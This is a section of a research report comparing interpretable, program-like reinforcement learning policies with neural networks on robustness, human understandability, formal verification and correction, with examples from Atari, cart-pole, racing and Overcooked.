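A normal Atari score can't reveal such a shortcut, because the agent trains and plays under the same conditions. *HackAtari* (2024) therefore introduced 50 variations on 16 games, and the collection has since grown to more than 224 variations on 33 games. The games' source code isn't public, so the tool overwrites parts of their memory while they run. For example, it stops the opponent in Pong as the ball approaches the agent by repeatedly resetting the opponent's vertical position.

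Many robustness tests make a task harder, so a drop in score may mean only that the new task is difficult. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* mostly uses changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The table gives some of its results for agents trained on the normal games. IMPALA is a deep method that collects experience from many copies of a game at once, and the version tested here has a more complex network than DQN's.

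| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner, flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

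In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, PPO's score fell from 31 to about 8 when all the cars stopped. The failure in Kangaroo seems strangest at first, because removing the monkeys leaves nothing to stop the player from reaching the top of the screen. Delfosse and colleagues had already found the likely reason. The mother kangaroo is supposed to climb up and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch. An agent that has learned to do this can't earn those points once the monkeys are gone.

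The results also differ considerably between networks. IMPALA's performance in Pong hardly dropped against the motionless opponent, and its average score over all the variations stayed above the human reference score. But it lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games chosen for a comparison with people.

About 130 people took part in that comparison, each playing one game. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the normal version for 15 minutes and the changed version for another 15. Their scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different. This supports the view that most of the changes don't make the games harder. It is a less fair comparison of adaptability, because people could keep learning during the last 15 minutes, while the agents' weights were fixed.

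Readable policies did somewhat better than deep ones. SCoBots with decision trees had the smallest overall drop, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Object-level input protected agents mainly against changes in a game's appearance, because a list of objects can leave out misleading information such as a boxer's colour. The list still includes other misleading information, such as the opponent's paddle, unless someone removes it.

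### What remains of the claim

Interpretable policies don't always generalize, and some networks do. Networks have finished the unseen tracks and solved the large grids, while a readable tree has failed at Pong with a hidden opponent. The tree that learned to follow walls in MiniGrid, described earlier, also got stuck when researchers moved the goal.

In *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a later version of their study, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues replace the claim with two conditions. The kind of policy must be able to express a solution that works on the new tasks, and the learning method must be able to find it. In the racing and grid experiments, both programs and networks could express such a solution, and the changes to reward and input helped the networks learn one.

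These conditions explain when a small programming language should help. By limiting what a policy can use, the language rules out many shortcuts before the search begins. It can also rule out the good policies if the programmer leaves out something they need. Much of the benefit comes from people's knowledge of the task, which they can often give to a network too by choosing its inputs.

Varied training can also make networks more robust. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, 2026) reports that a single network trained to race in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic driving simulator, drove reliably with 100 vehicles it had not trained on. The network received no description of the vehicle and had to adapt from its recent driving experience with it. This is a much harder test than a few extra tracks in TORCS, and no readable program has done anything similar.

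Programs probably keep an advantage on tasks that need an exact procedure that works at any size, as in the wide maze. A network would have to learn such a procedure from examples, and small errors could add up on larger problems. Programs written by coding agents might extend this advantage to more tasks, since they can use any data structure in Python. There is little evidence for this yet, because the Flappy Bird test included no networks.

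## Whether people can understand, check and correct interpretable policies

An interpretable policy would be worth having if people could work out what it will do, find its mistakes and fix them, even if it handled new tasks no better than a neural network. This is the main benefit that supporters promise, but few have tested it on people. In many papers, researchers only count nodes or rules and assume that fewer is better.

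### Tracing a decision by hand

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a rule list and a small neural network. For each policy, the participants looked at five states of the cart and pole and worked out which way the policy would push the cart. They finished faster with the tree and the rule list than with the network, and rated both clearly easier to understand and use.

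Silva and colleagues had greatly simplified the network so that people could do the sums, rounding its weights to two values and removing the nonlinear steps. When they showed participants the full network after the questionnaire, the participants consistently said they would have given up on it. So the study probably understates how much easier a small tree is to use than a trained network.

Silva and colleagues report times and ratings but not how many of the predictions were correct, so someone who misread the tree quickly and confidently would have counted in its favour. They also didn't ask anyone to find a fault or to predict what the cart would do over the next few seconds, tasks that are closer to what an engineer needs to do. The rule list balanced the pole less well than the tree, but they didn't ask participants whether they could see why.

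In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) tested more people on a harder game. They copied a PPO agent for Ms. Pac-Man into a decision tree and gave 50 participants four questions, each of which required finding the tree's action for some input values. They recorded the answers and the time taken, then asked for a trust rating from 1 to 5. They conclude that their method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust", but they present the results only as charts and state no average accuracy, time or rating. They also tested no other kind of policy, so the study can't show that the tree was easier to follow than the alternatives.

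A bigger problem is that the participants had to read 16 unnamed numbers, which a neural network had produced by compressing the screen. The first question gives feature 2 as 6,909.615, feature 4 as 2,007.798 and feature 12 as 15,111.683. Participants could compare these with the thresholds and reach the right leaf without learning anything about ghosts or pellets, so a correct answer shows that they can follow a flowchart but not that they understand the policy. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning. The questions also don't seem to belong to the tree in the paper, whose first test is on feature 13. The printed trees stop after three levels, while the reported scores come from the full trees.

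The same method produced a far more readable tree for landing a spacecraft, where the inputs are physical quantities. On one path, the tree fires the main engine if the craft is descending faster than 0.1 and its angular velocity is at most 0.02. A pilot could judge whether that rule makes sense, so this tree would have been a better subject for the study.

### Measuring interpretability without people

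User studies are too expensive to run for each of thousands of policies. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) propose two measurements that a computer can make instead. They first translate every policy into plain Python that performs one operation at a time, which they call *unfolding*. They then measure how long the program takes to choose one action, as a proxy for the effort of working out a single decision, and how many bytes it occupies, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. This is in line with Lipton's distinction between the two kinds of effort.

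This is one of their unfolded policies, for the car that has to rock its way out of a valley, with the variables renamed:

```
left  =  0.969*position - 30.830*velocity + 0.575
coast = -0.205*position + 22.592*velocity - 0.630
right = -0.763*position +  8.237*velocity + 0.054
choose the action with the highest value
```

If the car is at −0.5 and moving right at 0.01, the three values are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the values are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so the policy pushes left. At this position the policy pushes the way the car is already going, which builds up its swing.

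Unfolding proved necessary. Without it, policies of the same kind appeared almost equally interpretable regardless of size, because software libraries carry out much of the computation in fast operations that hide the number of steps.

Kohler and colleagues used imitation to produce about 40,000 small policies for 16 tasks. These included linear formulas, trees with 4 to 128 nodes, and tiny networks with at most two layers of 16 units. Trees took less time than networks to choose an action, because a tree follows only one path. But the program for a tree has to list every path, so the program for a network with a similar number of parameters could be shorter. Which one counts as more interpretable therefore depends on whether the measure is running time or program length.

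More interpretable policies didn't always perform worse. In the landing task, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing reward, and a tiny network offered the best compromise between interpretability and performance. In Pong, a tree offered the best compromise, and the least interpretable policies failed to solve the game. On simple control tasks, the copies almost always matched the networks they imitated, but on simulated robots and Atari games they performed much worse on average. That gap can't be attributed to readable trees alone, because it also includes the results of tiny networks and any losses from imitation.

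Neither measure captures whether people can understand the features a policy uses. A processor takes as long to compare "feature 12" with a threshold as it does to compare the height of a ball, so neither measure would detect the problem with the Ms. Pac-Man tree. Loops are also difficult to measure. The earlier Pong program that follows the ball through its bounces would unfold to a different length in each state, although the loop makes it short enough to read. Kohler and colleagues accept that loops need more work.

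They support their method by citing earlier user studies in which people found trees easier than equations. The time measure agrees with those studies. The size measure sometimes favours networks, which they take as support for Lipton's remark that a compact network can be clearer than a deep tree. This is weak support, because when the two measures can favour different models, almost any ranking would match some earlier finding or opinion. The measures are useful for comparing two trees with the same named inputs, but they can't replace asking people.

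### Proving a property of a policy

People can check a policy without reading all of it. In *formal verification*, a computer proves that a statement holds for every state in some range, whereas a test covers only the states it reaches. Kohler and colleagues give the example of checking whether a policy for the landing task can ever push the craft downwards when it is just above the ground. A program called a solver uses logical deduction to look for a state where this happens. If it proves that none exists, the policy will never make that mistake.

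The small Pong tree from the start of this report is easy to verify. It moves up if `gap > 4`, down if `gap < -4` and otherwise stays still. To prove that it never moves down when the ball is more than 10 pixels above the paddle, we only need to check the one path that leads to DOWN. That path requires a gap below −4, and the gap can't be both below −4 and above 10. For a larger tree, a solver repeats this check for each leaf.

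A network has no such list of cases. In a common design, each hidden unit either outputs 0 or passes its input on, and each combination of these states gives a different formula for the output. A network with two layers of 64 units has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Solvers can rule out huge numbers of them at once, but can still take a very long time.

Bastani and colleagues measured the difference using *robustness*, how far all the inputs can shift before the policy might change its action. For the small Pong tree, suppose the ball is 10 pixels above the paddle. If the ball is really 3 pixels lower and the paddle 3 pixels higher, the gap falls to 4 and the tree no longer moves the paddle up, so the tree tolerates errors of just under 3 pixels in each height. For their 769-node Atari Pong tree, a computer found the exact tolerance in under three seconds for each of five states.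 For a network with the same inputs, the computation took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and gave no answer for the fifth after an hour. The answers for the network were also much less precise.

Those figures come from 2018, and tools for checking networks have improved since. Kohler and colleagues used a newer tool on their tiny networks and still found that less interpretable networks took longer to check.

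Verma and colleagues used a solver to prove a smoothness property of a racing program found by PROPEL. The program has the same form as the acceleration program shown earlier, with slightly different numbers. If the engine speed has changed by less than 0.003 in total over the last six readings, the acceleration changes by less than 0.63 from one step to the next. The solver took 0.49 seconds to prove this.

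The program is short enough to check roughly by hand. Reaching the centre line switches the target engine speed from 0.39 to 0.45, which changes the main term by 3.54 × 0.06, or about 0.21. The small changes in engine speed can alter the last term by at most 53.39 × 0.003, or about 0.16. The other contributions are tiny, so the total change stays well below 0.63. The guarantee is modest, though, because a change of 0.63 is large for an accelerator whose range is 0 to 1, and a car that accelerates smoothly can still leave the track.

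### What a proof assumes about the environment

Robustness and smoothness concern only the policy, but whether the policy ever loses also depends on how the environment responds, so the solver needs equations for the environment too. Bastani and colleagues had none for Atari Pong, so they couldn't prove that their tree always wins.

They attempted such a proof for their simplified one-player Pong, where the paddle is at the bottom of the screen. The game can go on forever, and a solver can't check infinitely many steps, so they used the solver to try to prove that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, the paddle returns it there within 40 steps. If this holds, each return puts the ball where the same guarantee applies again, so the paddle can keep returning it indefinitely. Both the ball's movement and the tree's choices follow linear rules within each region of states,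 so the problem can be written as a large set of linear inequalities, which solvers handle well.

In a task where a cart must move right while balancing a pole, the solver took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps if it starts close to upright. A test episode lasts 200 steps. The proof also relies on a linear approximation of the physics, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

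Every such proof is about a model, so it can't cover what the model leaves out. The simplified Pong has no friction, every bounce is perfect, and the ball's vertical speed never falls below a fixed minimum. The policy also receives the exact position of everything. Bastani and colleagues argue that engineers have good equations for most real robots, which makes the approach practical for those robots. But the deep policy that Raffin and colleagues trained for a small robot walked well in simulation and barely moved on the real machine, and a proof about the simulator would not have helped.

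### Correcting a rule and checking it again

The proof for the simplified Pong failed at first. The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The network that the tree came from didn't fail from that position. It may fail from others, but Bastani and colleagues had no way to check.

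A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows how a person can fix this kind of fault. The screen is 30 units wide, and the paddle reaches 4 units to either side of its centre and moves 1 unit per step. One part of the policy simply follows the ball's direction:

```
if the ball is moving right:  move right
otherwise:                    move left
```

Suppose the ball is at 27, moving right by 2 units per step, and will reach the bottom in three steps. It bounces off the side wall on the way, so the paddle turns back too early. A person who traces this case can add a rule at the top:

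```
if the ball is past 26 and more than 3 units right of the paddle:  move right
```

| | Ball | Paddle, original policy | Paddle, edited policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 27 | 21 | 21 |
| After 1 step | 29 | 22 | 22 |
| After 2 steps | 29 | 23 | 23 |
| After 3 steps | 27 | 22 | 24 |

Under the original policy, the paddle covers 18 to 26 and misses the ball, while under the edited policy it covers 20 to 28 and catches it. The person then has to check the whole policy again, because the new rule might send the paddle the wrong way when a ball is about to cross the screen to the left.

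Bastani and colleagues did the same with the real tree. They examined the counterexample, found a region where the tree took a clearly bad action, and added a node at the top that chooses a safer action in that region. The solver then proved that the edited tree never loses the simplified game. Making the paddle one unit longer without changing the policy also solved the problem. Each check took less than five seconds.

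An engineer could put the same extra rule in front of a neural network. The tree's advantage is that a solver can find the fault and then prove that the correction didn't cause another fault.

When no equations are available, people can only rerun the policy and compare scores. Ringer and Tokic prune trees this way and record each accepted cut and its effect on the score, so others can trace how the final tree was produced. One recorded step reduces a cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six without lowering its score. But reruns are only tests, and the 31-node Pong tree had also passed its tests.

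All of these corrections came from researchers. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let 50 participants work with AI teammates in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soups. Deep agents for this game can be poor partners. One stood still for about 80% of the remaining game after a person used a strategy it wasn't used to, putting an ingredient on a counter for it to pick up.

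Paleja and colleagues trained tree policies with PPO to play a cooking game with a human teammate, and built an editor that displays the tree. Some participants could edit their teammate's tree after each round. Their teams improved over the rounds and did better than teams in which the person couldn't edit the tree. But teams with a neural network instead of a tree scored higher still, and every team did worse than a simple hand-written strategy for sharing the work. So people could improve a policy by editing it, but not enough to make up for starting with a weaker one.

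### Policies that outgrow their readers

Trees for harder tasks are usually larger. At ten seconds per node, reading VIPER's 3-node tree for balancing a pole would take half a minute, its 769-node tree for Atari Pong about two hours, and its 9,757-node tree for the half-cheetah 27 hours, by which time the reader would have forgotten most of it. Computers can still check some trees that are too large for people to read. Calculating robustness took under three seconds for the 769-node Pong tree and 36 to 40 seconds for a Pong tree with 7,967 nodes.

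Kohler and colleagues tried to use the properties of a task to predict how interpretable a good policy for it would be. The number of inputs was the best predictor for both measures, and it mattered far more than any other property for the time to choose an action. Some fairly interpretable policies solved Pong (20 inputs) and some solved the half-cheetah (17 inputs), but none of their small policies, including the small networks, solved Seaquest (180 inputs).

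A policy can be kept short if each of its actions covers many steps. Paleja and colleagues' trees ask yes-or-no questions about the kitchen and choose actions such as "get an onion", and a separate route-finding program works out how to reach the onion. Programmers normally handle complexity this way, but a person who reads the tree has to trust the route-finder or check it separately. Even so, small trees were difficult to train, so Paleja and colleagues trained large ones and then removed the branches that the policy could never reach or didn't need. Some leaves also choose among several actions at random, because trees without this randomness learned less well. The randomness makes the teammate harder to predict.

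Coding agents now write programs much longer than these trees. None of the user studies above tested such programs, so how well people can follow them is still unknown.

### Readable policies with the wrong goal

A policy can be short, clear and formally checked, and still do the wrong thing because its reward was badly chosen. In cart-pole, the agent earns a point for every step on which the pole hasn't fallen. Bastani and colleagues' tree and network both earned the maximum, but neither passed a check of whether the cart and pole would settle at rest, which the reward didn't measure. Even for the tree they copied from a classical controller, they could use the solver to guarantee settling only when the cart and pole start very close to rest.

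Someone who read the first tree might have predicted the problem, which a score of 200 out of 200 does not reveal. The tree could only push the cart left or right, always with the same force, so the cart could never stand still.

Silva and colleagues' wildfire tree is a similar case. Its drones check how far away the fire is to the north and west, fly in those directions, and never fly south or east. This works because every simulated fire spreads from southeast to northwest. The tree scored much better than the network, but a firefighter who read it would see that the drones couldn't follow a fire after the wind changed. The flaw in one of the Ms. Pac-Man agents in *ReShap* is even easier to see. Its tree is a single leaf that always chooses action 8, so it hasn't learned to respond to the game.

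Readers noticed in much the same way that the Pong agent watched its opponent instead of the ball. But these policies were small, or had one striking feature. The robot walkers that earned most of their reward by staying upright also used named quantities, yet the problem is much easier to see from the distance they covered than from the 14 weighted terms behind each motor. A solver can't make up for this, because it checks only the properties that someone has thought to write down. Bastani and colleagues already knew that a good controller should be stable, which is how they discovered that their perfect-scoring cart-pole policies were unstable.
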